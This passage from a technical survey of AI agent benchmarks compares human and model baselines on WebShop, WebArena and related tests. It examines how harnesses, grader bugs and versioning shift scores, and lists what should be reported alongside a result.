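The last column shows no meaningful difference, but changing the model had a visible effect. With direct prompting, Gemini Pro succeeded on 21 requests and GPT-4-Turbo on 44. GPT-4-Turbo succeeded on 8.0% of the easy requests and 2.2% of the hard ones.

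Liu and colleagues gave all 27 models in AgentBench the same plain chain-of-thought format, with one attempt per task and no random sampling. This is a sound way to rank models, and it showed things that a paper about one agent would miss. For example, Llama-2-13b and Llama-2-70b had almost the same overall score (0.77 and 0.78). This surprised Liu and colleagues enough that they reran both models, and they got the same result.

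A fixed prompt still favours models that happen to suit it. On AgentBench's database tasks, 53.3% of runs ended because the output had the wrong format, and the agent got no second try. The low scores there partly measure how well models follow a template, and they can't show how well the same models would query a database with a prompt adapted to each one.

### Trained models

Trained baselines can show which components a task needs if researchers remove them one at a time. Yao and colleagues' imitation agent consists of two language models that were small even in 2022. BART, trained on 1,421 human examples, writes searches, and BERT, trained on 9,558 human clicks, picks buttons.

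Starting the button-picking model from random parameters instead of BERT's cut the success rate by nearly two thirds. Replacing the learned searches with the text of the request lowered it by only about three points. The agent therefore relied heavily on general knowledge of English to choose products, but gained little from learning to search. Giving it a memory of its last few actions lowered its score slightly, from 59.9 to 57.3, though an agent from a later generation might well use that memory better.

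A trained baseline can't show general ability unless the test includes tasks unlike the training ones. A clear example is AgentLM-70b, which is Llama2-70b trained on runs from AgentBench's environments, including ALFWorld and WebShop. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the training raised the average success rate over nine environments from 4.5% to 14.7%:

| Environment | Llama2-70b | AgentLM-70b | GPT-4 |
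|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 3.0 | 50.7 | 43.3 |
| WebShop | 13.1 | 31.1 | 39.0 |
| Tool queries | 0.0 | 13.3 | 68.3 |
| BabyAI | 19.6 | 27.7 | 56.2 |
| WebArena | 3.3 | 5.3 | 15.1 |
| Text adventures | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.0 |
| Average of all nine | 4.5 | 14.7 | 47.9 |

ALFWorld and WebShop account for 72% of AgentLM-70b's gain. Ma and colleagues correctly stress that the model also improved elsewhere, and the tool queries are the best evidence for this. On ALFWorld alone, AgentLM-70b would look like a better agent than GPT-4, but GPT-4 beat it in all eight other environments. The results for AgentGym's trained agents could be misread in the same way.

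### People

Only WebShop and WebArena come with a measured human success rate, and both need some care.

Five computer science graduate students attempted WebArena, averaging 110 seconds per task. They did one task from each of the 170 templates, while the models were tested on all 812 tasks. The published percentages are consistent with 59 successes on 79 information-seeking tasks and 74 on the other 91. The students had nearly the same instructions as the models, including the hint, and recognised every impossible task. The percentages imply that there were seven of these.

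Half of their 37 failures were ordinary slips, such as misreading the request, giving a customer's name without the email address, or leaving part of a form blank. Without these, their success rate would have been about 89%. But Zhou and colleagues point out that an average user may not know what a merge request is, so people without a technical background would probably do worse than 78.24%.

The difference in task samples didn't matter in 2023, when the best model was more than 60 points behind the students, but it matters once agents get close. With 170 tasks, the standard error of the human score is about 3.2 points. An agent tested on all 812 tasks would need to score about 85% for its lead over the students to be clearly more than chance. A better test would run the agent on the same 170 tasks and compare its results with the students' task by task.

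WebShop's 59.6% human success rate is for experts. The average worker succeeded 50% of the time, and Yao and colleagues say that some workers lacked the patience the task requires. The experts looked at an average of 11.3 pages per purchase, with a maximum of 114. They also saw fuller pages than the models did.

The experts made a perfect purchase on 59.6% of requests, but their last searches would have allowed one on 87.8%. In about 28 requests out of 100, then, they had found a product that would have earned full marks but bought the wrong product, or the wrong size of the right one. An agent that scores above 59.6% has done better than shoppers who couldn't see the hidden attributes that decide the grade.

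TravelPlanner doesn't report a measured human score. Twenty graduate students wrote its reference plans, taking about 12 minutes for each, and Xie and colleagues accepted only plans that passed the grading script, so the human pass rate is 100% by construction. The paper doesn't give the share of first attempts that passed, which a measured score would require.

In AgentBoard, people rated the progress of the models' runs but did not attempt the tasks for a score. AgentBench's main results don't include a human score either. AgentGym's training data includes human runs, but Xi and colleagues filtered them by success, so these runs can't be used to estimate how often people succeed.

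### The scores in 2026

Baselines have advanced furthest on WebShop. In *COMAP*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared prompted commercial models with small models they trained. Their method adds a second model that predicts what the shop will return after a proposed action, so the agent can reconsider before it clicks. A simpler version needs no training and asks one model both to predict and to choose. Xie, Wang and colleagues trained small models in a shop of 1,000 products, using a program that tracks progress.

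| System | Kind | Success rate on WebShop | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ReAct | Prompted | 18.6% | Liu, Wang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ReAct | Prompted | 55.1% | Liu, Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4, ReAct | Prompted | 64.9% | Liu, Wang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReAct | Prompted | 70.2% | Liu, Wang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, predicting first | Prompted | 73.5% | Liu, Wang and colleagues |
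| Qwen3-8B, COMAP | Trained | 68.1% | Liu, Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, ReAct with full history | Prompted | 3.8% | Xie, Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, progress tracker | Trained | 76.8% | Xie, Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B, progress tracker | Trained | 78.8% | Xie, Wang and colleagues |

In 2022 the best trained agent solved half as many requests as the experts. Since then, a large model given only a prompt and a small trained model have both exceeded the experts' 59.6%. These results don't show that the agents shop better than people, because neither study tested people, and Xie, Wang and colleagues used a much smaller shop.

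The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 18.6% in one study and 3.8% in the other, although both studies call the method ReAct. The two halves of the table therefore report results from different tests, so methods can't be ranked across them.

Both studies also measure their gains from this weak model. In the study by Xie, Wang and colleagues, it earned an average reward of 7.0, while the rule that buys the first result earned 45.6 in the full shop. Much of the climb from 3.8% to 76.8% may come from learning to finish a purchase at all. Neither study reports a score for the first-result rule, which would take almost no compute to run and would show how much of the gain is shopping skill.

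The trained agents are somewhat brittle too. When Xie, Wang and colleagues reworded the requests without changing their meaning, the success rate of their 8-billion-parameter model fell from 76.8% to 72.2%.

WebShop still separates weak models from strong ones, since the prompted models range from 18.6% to 70.2%. It is less useful for comparing the strongest models. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are 5.3 points apart with the same prompting method, which is less than the gap of about 6 points needed to rule out chance even with 500 requests. GPT-5.4 has also since been superseded.

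*WebATLAS* (Cheng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reported a success rate of 63% on WebArena-Lite, the smaller version of WebArena, up from an earlier best of 53.9%. These figures can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 14.41% or the students' 78.24%, which are for the full benchmark. Today's models are stronger than those of 2025, so these results are best read as a minimum for what web agents can do now.

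The kind of system matters as much as its score. The agent that held the earlier record used a model fine-tuned for the specific websites. Cheng and colleagues don't change the model's parameters. Instead, simpler agents explore the sites before the test and record what each action leads to, and the main agent looks up the likely result of an action before taking it. The explorers get no reward for completing tasks, which keeps the answers from leaking. Still, an agent with records of the four sites has an advantage over one that sees them for the first time, as Zhou and colleagues' agents did, so the categories "prompted" and "trained" no longer cover every system.

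The best scores on TravelPlanner at launch were 0.6% and 4.4% in its two modes. Zhang and colleagues' small trained models reached about 32% in 2026, though the models used a step-by-step interface that prevents some errors.

Solver-assisted planners change the test further, because the language model translates the request into formal constraints and a conventional program called a solver searches for a plan that satisfies them. TravelPlanner suits this approach unusually well because its flights, hotels and restaurants are listed in fixed tables, its rules are written as a script, and every request has at least one valid plan. If the solver has the grader's rules and the model translates the request correctly, a complete search will find a passing plan, given enough time.

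A high score from a solver-assisted planner would therefore show that the model can translate requests accurately. The solver would have done the planning, and the system's developers would have supplied the eight commonsense rules that the benchmark deliberately leaves unstated. This may be the sensible way to build a travel assistant, but as a baseline it should be grouped with greedy search, and its score is weak evidence of how well a prompted model plans.

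AgentBench, AgentBoard and AgentGym all include ALFWorld. In recent tests by Liu, Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 solved 80.6% of the ALFWorld games set in new rooms, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 80.2%. GPT-4 solved 78.0% of AgentBench's 50 ALFWorld games in 2023 and 43.3% of AgentBoard's 134, so scores have either barely changed in three years or nearly doubled, depending on which launch baseline is used.

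## The software around the model, and what must be reported with a score

Two 2026 studies got very different WebShop scores for the same prompted model, Qwen3-8B. They used different shops and presumably different harnesses, the software around the model. Changing the harness can change a score by more than the difference between two leading models, yet few published scores come with a full description of the harness.

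### How a harness enters a score

A model keeps no state between steps. Its only input at each step is the prompt the harness builds, and its reply has no effect until the harness turns it into an action.

The harness determines how much of a run's history the model receives. AgentBench keeps at most 3,500 tokens and drops the oldest rounds to stay within that limit. A run ends early if the model can't accept even that much. A typical WebShop run, at about 1,200 tokens, fits. A run as long as a typical WebArena task, about 15,000 tokens, would lose more than three quarters of its history, perhaps including the page with the answer.

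Next, the harness has to find an action in the model's reply, and this step often fails. More than half of the database runs in AgentBench's outcome table ended in a format error with no retry, so any correct query in those replies never ran.

Some harnesses return an error when a reply is badly formatted and let the model try again. Suppose a model breaks the format in 10% of its replies, and the errors are independent. Without retries, it gets through a ten-step run 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With one retry per step, it gets through 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

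The harness also determines when an agent stops, usually through a limit on steps or time. Buchanan and colleagues found that timeouts ended more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in the simpler Terminus-2, but most of that gap disappeared when both had 32 times as long, so it was mainly a difference in speed.

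*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran AgentBench's tasks in the same harness it used for six other benchmarks. It kept the tasks and success criteria but replaced AgentBench's text templates with structured tool calls. The table compares UniACE's scores with the original ones.

| Environment | GPT-3.5-Turbo, original | GPT-3.5-Turbo, shared harness | Llama-2-70B, original | Llama-2-70B, shared harness |
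|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 36.7 | 63.3 | 13.0 | 55.5 |
| WebShop | 64.1 | 56.5 | 5.6 | 54.9 |
| Knowledge graph | 25.9 | 58.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Card game | 33.7 | 26.9 | 21.3 | 0.6 |

On WebShop, Llama-2-70B originally scored far below a rule that buys the first search result. In the shared harness, it beat that rule and scored almost as high as GPT-3.5-Turbo. It needed an average of 21 steps per purchase, against 4.2 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so a tight turn limit would have hidden most of its ability.

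The shared harness can also affect scores. Under it, Llama-2-70B's scores on the knowledge graph and the card game fell almost to zero. The comparison is less reliable for GPT-3.5-Turbo because OpenAI has served several versions under that name. But Zhu and colleagues' reading of the records suggests that most of its gain on databases came from fewer parsing failures, which is consistent with AgentBench's own outcome table.

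### One model in several harnesses

The harness affects newer models' scores too. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software engineering tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness called SEAL, and 55.4% with Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the 4.9-point range among the six leading models in SEAL. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, from a leaderboard run by Morph, a software vendor. Anthropic makes both Opus and Claude Code and can fit each to the other, so the gain may not carry over to other companies' models.

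Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran a controlled test on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes in real code. The bare harness kept the whole history, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool. The improved one shortened the history, offered fewer tools and retried after failures. The full one added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and the option to return to an earlier state. Each score is the average of two runs:

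| Model | Bare | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Solve rates were 8.5 to 13 points higher with the full harness than with the bare one, while models in the same harness were never more than 5 points apart. The improved harness used 36% fewer tokens than the bare one.

The table is good evidence that the harness changes scores, but only weak evidence that it changes how the models rank. Zhang, Xu and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. The other gaps are at most 5 points on 100 tasks, which could also be due to chance.

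Xu, Wen and Li (2026), in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, tested harness changes on several AgentBench environments. They ran Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on training tasks and gave the records to GPT-5.5, which proposed changes to the harness. They kept a change only if it raised accuracy on the same training tasks. After six rounds, they froze the harness and tested it on new tasks. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 16.5% to 88.1% on ALFWorld and from 29.5% to 45.5% on WebShop, with no change to the model's parameters.

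They then ran three of the strongest models of mid-2026 in the same harness, without adapting it to any of them. Each cell shows the score without that harness, then with it.

| Environment | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 93.6 → 95.4 | 97.2 → 98.1 | 96.3 → 96.3 |
| WebShop | 75.1 → 75.8 | 73.8 → 82.7 | 67.3 → 68.1 |
| Databases | 67.7 → 75.0 | 71.7 → 74.3 | 76.5 → 78.4 |
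| Linux terminal | 47.4 → 53.1 | 50.4 → 50.8 | 50.0 → 48.6 |

Across these environments and three customer-service ones, the average gains were 2.8, 4.4 and 3.4 points. Most gains are far smaller than Qwen3-4B's, partly because strong models make fewer of the mistakes this harness catches and partly because they have almost no room to improve on ALFWorld. The exception is Opus 4.8's gain of 8.9 points on WebShop, which moves it from just behind GPT-5.5 to well ahead of it. On 200 tasks, that gain is about two standard errors, so it is probably real.

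The WebShop harness does part of the agent's task. It removes price words from searches, corrects clicks that nearly match a button, and blocks a purchase while a colour or size from the request is on the page but not selected. Blocking a purchase is evaluative feedback, so the "No" for feedback in Chen and colleagues' comparison is correct for the shop itself but not for every agent tested in it.

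The harness's stored lessons can also be wrong. One is that a price about 5% over budget can be acceptable, but WebShop's reward gives no price credit to a purchase over the limit.

### Is the model or the harness more important?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable leading models. Studies that cover a wider range of models mostly find that the choice of model matters more.

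*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) divides the variance in coding agents' ability among the model, the harness (the "scaffold") and the pairing of the two. Among runs in which every model appeared in at least two harnesses and every harness had at least two models, the model accounted for 81% of the variance, the harness for 14% and the pairing for 5%. With all 166 runs included, the harness's share rises to 38%, but most of those models or harnesses appear only once, so the data can't reliably separate the model's effect from the harness's.

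*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fits a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks and finds that the range of model effects is 5.2 times the range of harness effects. Terminal-Bench's developers also found that the model matters more on average, as Buchanan and colleagues note. The two effects are closer in size on the SWE-bench leaderboard. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), a model's scores there typically span 15.6 points across harnesses, and a harness's scores span 12.0 points across models. When a team resubmitted the same model and harness at a later date, its score typically changed by 5.4 points.

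Whether the model or the harness affects scores more depends heavily on which models a study includes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models because their coding scores were nearly equal, so differences between models could have little effect. In their test, the average variance was 18.5 between harnesses and 2.4 between models. Adding a fourth model that scored 25 points lower in every harness would raise the variance between models to about 119, while the variance between harnesses would stay at about 18. The model therefore explains most of the difference between a strong agent and a weak one, but the harness can decide the order of agents with similar scores at the top of a leaderboard.

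A reader also cannot correct a score by subtracting a fixed bonus for a good harness. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with an agent from the company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with that agent and 38% to 39% in two other harnesses. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a set of scientific tasks, compared four models in both Claude Code and Codex and found that neither harness was consistently better.

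Small experiments can exaggerate the effects of harness settings. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one setting shifted GPT-4o's score by 26.7 points, but that was only four of the 15 tasks. Rerunning a different model with nothing changed shifted its score by two tasks.

### When the leaderboard's own software is wrong

A mistake in the code that runs the benchmark can also look like a harness effect. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and the τ²-Bench leaderboard using only their published files.

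HAL includes airline tasks in which an agent changes reservations for a simulated customer. Nine models ran them in two harnesses, one written for this benchmark and one for general use. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the general harness scored 13 points lower, which suggests that general-purpose software substantially reduces scores.

Most of that penalty came from the grader, which runs only when an episode formally ends, for instance when the agent hands the customer over to a person or the customer sends a stop signal. The general harness usually sent a closing message and quit before the customer could reply, so the grader never ran and HAL recorded the episode as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of the specialised harness's episodes but only 51% of the general one's.

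Liu replayed the saved actions and applied the benchmark's rule to the missing episodes. This raised the general harness's success rate from 30% to 43% and closed the gap.

Much of that rise came from tasks that only require looking something up. The rule passes these whenever the database ends up unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would pass. On tasks that require a change to the database, the rate rose only from 28% to 33%. In the corrected figures, the two harnesses perform about equally under the same lenient rule, but the general one may not have completed every task it now gets credit for.

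HAL's cost column had a different error. The software logged some model calls at two levels and added up both, so of the 134 runs that Liu could check, the reported cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 and correct in 46. One airline run that HAL lists at $149.98 cost $74.99. HAL's pages now carry a warning about its costs, which may also apply to the ninefold cost difference between two agents on Online-Mind2Web. If only one of those costs is doubled, the true ratio is about 5 or 18.

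The saved trajectories were unreliable too. The grader checks an episode by carrying out the correct actions itself, and the software saved these actions in the same list as the agent's. The grader's actions appear in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the record contains a complete correct solution. A model trained on such records would learn partly from the grader's actions.

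On τ²-Bench, researchers can apply a new grader to old runs, which should keep old and new scores comparable. Liu found that this creates its own problems:

- An announced fix to the banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- New criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks changed 77 of 800 outcomes, some in each direction, and reversed the order of two models. The release notes listed the changes without a warning that scores were no longer comparable.
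- A bug made the software rebuild some telecom tasks without the customer's tools. Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program reported the new scores without an error.

HAL's maintainers reproduced all three of its errors within five weeks and added notices to the leaderboard, but the published numbers and archived files did not change. Liu could find the errors in the two leaderboards only because both publish their runs.

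### What benchmark papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, checked how much a reader can learn about an evaluation from the paper and its public code. They scored eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older, static tests: HumanEval and MBPP for programming, GSM8K for school mathematics and MMLU for general knowledge. Each of these five fields could earn 0, 0.5 or 1:

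- Benchmark identity: the version, the tasks used and the grader.
- Harness specification: the software and its version, the prompt, the tools, the stopping rule and an exact copy of the environment.
- Inference settings: the model, the sampling method, the number of attempts per task and the date.
- Cost: tokens, time or money.
- Failure breakdown: how many runs failed in each way.

The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported what its runs cost, and none identified its environment precisely enough for someone else to be sure of using the same one. The harness field, which doesn't apply to the static tests, slightly raises the agent average, which would be 0.36 without it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest instead that this field pulls the agent papers down.

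The audit covers only two of the six benchmarks in this comparison. AgentBench scored 0.70, the highest of the agent papers, and WebArena scored 0.50. Both earned full marks for inference settings and nothing for cost. AgentBench also earned full marks for its table of how runs ended. Moghadasi and Ghaderi dropped AgentBoard because they couldn't get a readable copy of enough of the paper, and WebShop, TravelPlanner and AgentGym weren't in their sample.

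One person did all the scoring, and some decisions were close. Moghadasi and Ghaderi name two for AgentBench that could have gone the other way, which would put its score anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80. They also stress that the score measures disclosure, not quality, so a careful experiment can score badly if its write-up leaves out details.

### What to report with a score

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
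|---|---|---|
| Task subset | How many tasks, and how the team chose them | At least five different tests go by the name WebShop |
| Interface | What the agent sees and which actions it may take | The same shopping tasks gave 57% through web pages and 68% through a search engine |
| Feedback allowed | Any hint or warning beyond the environment's normal output | A warning about the wrong colour does part of the task |
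| Training data | Tasks, runs or site records that the model or the harness learned from | A model trained on ALFWorld beat GPT-4 there and lost to it everywhere else |
| Harness | Version, prompt, history limit, parsing, retries, step and time limits | Llama-2-70B went from 5.6 to 54.9 on AgentBench's WebShop in a new harness |
| Grader version | The release of the grader and tasks, the measure, and the share of runs graded | A new grader moved one model up four places, and another never ran on half the episodes |
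| Number of runs | Attempts per task, and how the team combined them | An identical rerun can change a score, and the best of several attempts isn't comparable with one |
| Cost | Tokens, money and time, with retries included | Two agents with equal scores can differ several times over in price |
| Saved trajectories | Full records, with the author of each action | Other people can find grading errors only if they can read the runs |

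Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a more detailed "harness card", which also covers permissions, logging and checks on the model's output. They recommend testing at least two models in at least two harnesses to support a claim about models. Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide a file format that harnesses fill in automatically after each run, so that disclosure doesn't depend on someone remembering to do it.

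Two published WebShop scores show why the list is needed. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports a success rate of 35.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Xu and colleagues report 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro without their adapted harness. A reader comparing only these scores might conclude that the newer model is 31 points better at shopping.

Xu and colleagues report most of the details a reader needs to interpret the 67.3%. The score covers 200 AgentBench test requests, with search and click as the only actions, no training on the task and no warnings from the adapted harness. The model got one attempt per request, with no random sampling, up to 20 steps and about 32,000 tokens of context. Xu and colleagues also released their code, but their cost figures cover building the adapted harness and not the test runs.

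The main difficulty is knowing what the score measures, because 67.3% of 200 requests is 134.6 purchases. Either the figure is an average reward or it doesn't cover exactly 200 attempts. The scores reported for open models on the same test all correspond to whole numbers of purchases, so the two sets of scores may use different measures under one name.

*Depth Before Breadth* clearly reports both an average reward of 42.5 and a success rate of 35.9%, but it copied its figures for commercial models from earlier papers. The 15-turn limit it gives for its own experiments may not apply to those figures. To find the task subset, prompt, harness and number of runs behind the 35.9%, a reader has to consult the paper that first reported it.

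If 67.3 is an average reward, the gap between the models is about 25 points rather than 31. Some of that gap could come from differences in the tasks or the harness, since changing only the harness moved Llama-2-70B's score by 49 points. The newer model is probably better, but we can't tell from these two scores by how much. Running both models in one harness on the same 200 requests would take at most 8,000 model calls and settle the question.

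### Versioned benchmarks

Researchers can name the grader version they used only if the benchmark has versions. Buchanan and colleagues argue that every release should have a number, an exact fingerprint of each task and a public list of changes. Changes in outside software will keep breaking tasks, so fixing them once isn't enough.

The first version of *GameSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write code for video games, fixes 12 games and 150 tasks, along with the exact releases of the games, tests and harness. Each result is tied to a version, because adding games would change the average. τ²-Bench now keeps scores from its 1.x and 2.0 releases on separate leaderboard tabs, with a warning that they aren't comparable.

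The cost is a break in the record. If last year's agent scored 60% on version 1 and a new one scores 70% on version 2, some of the gain may come from repairs to the benchmark. The line that Buchanan and colleagues fitted for Terminal-Bench helps to separate the two:

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

By this formula, the repairs account for about 4.5 of the 10 points. The formula describes the general trend but is unreliable for a single agent. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than 7 points above what it predicts.

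Rerunning the old agents is more accurate, but it costs money and is impossible once a company has withdrawn the model. Applying the new grader to saved runs is cheaper, but fair only if the instructions haven't changed. An agent shouldn't fail for breaking a requirement that only the repaired instructions mention, such as Terminal-Bench's rule about the unchanged database file.

A benchmark that never changes avoids all this, but its errors stay in every score and matter more as agents improve. Human baselines are especially hard to carry over to a revised benchmark. For example, the students' score on WebArena has no direct equivalent on WebArena Verified, and getting one would mean paying people to attempt the tasks again.
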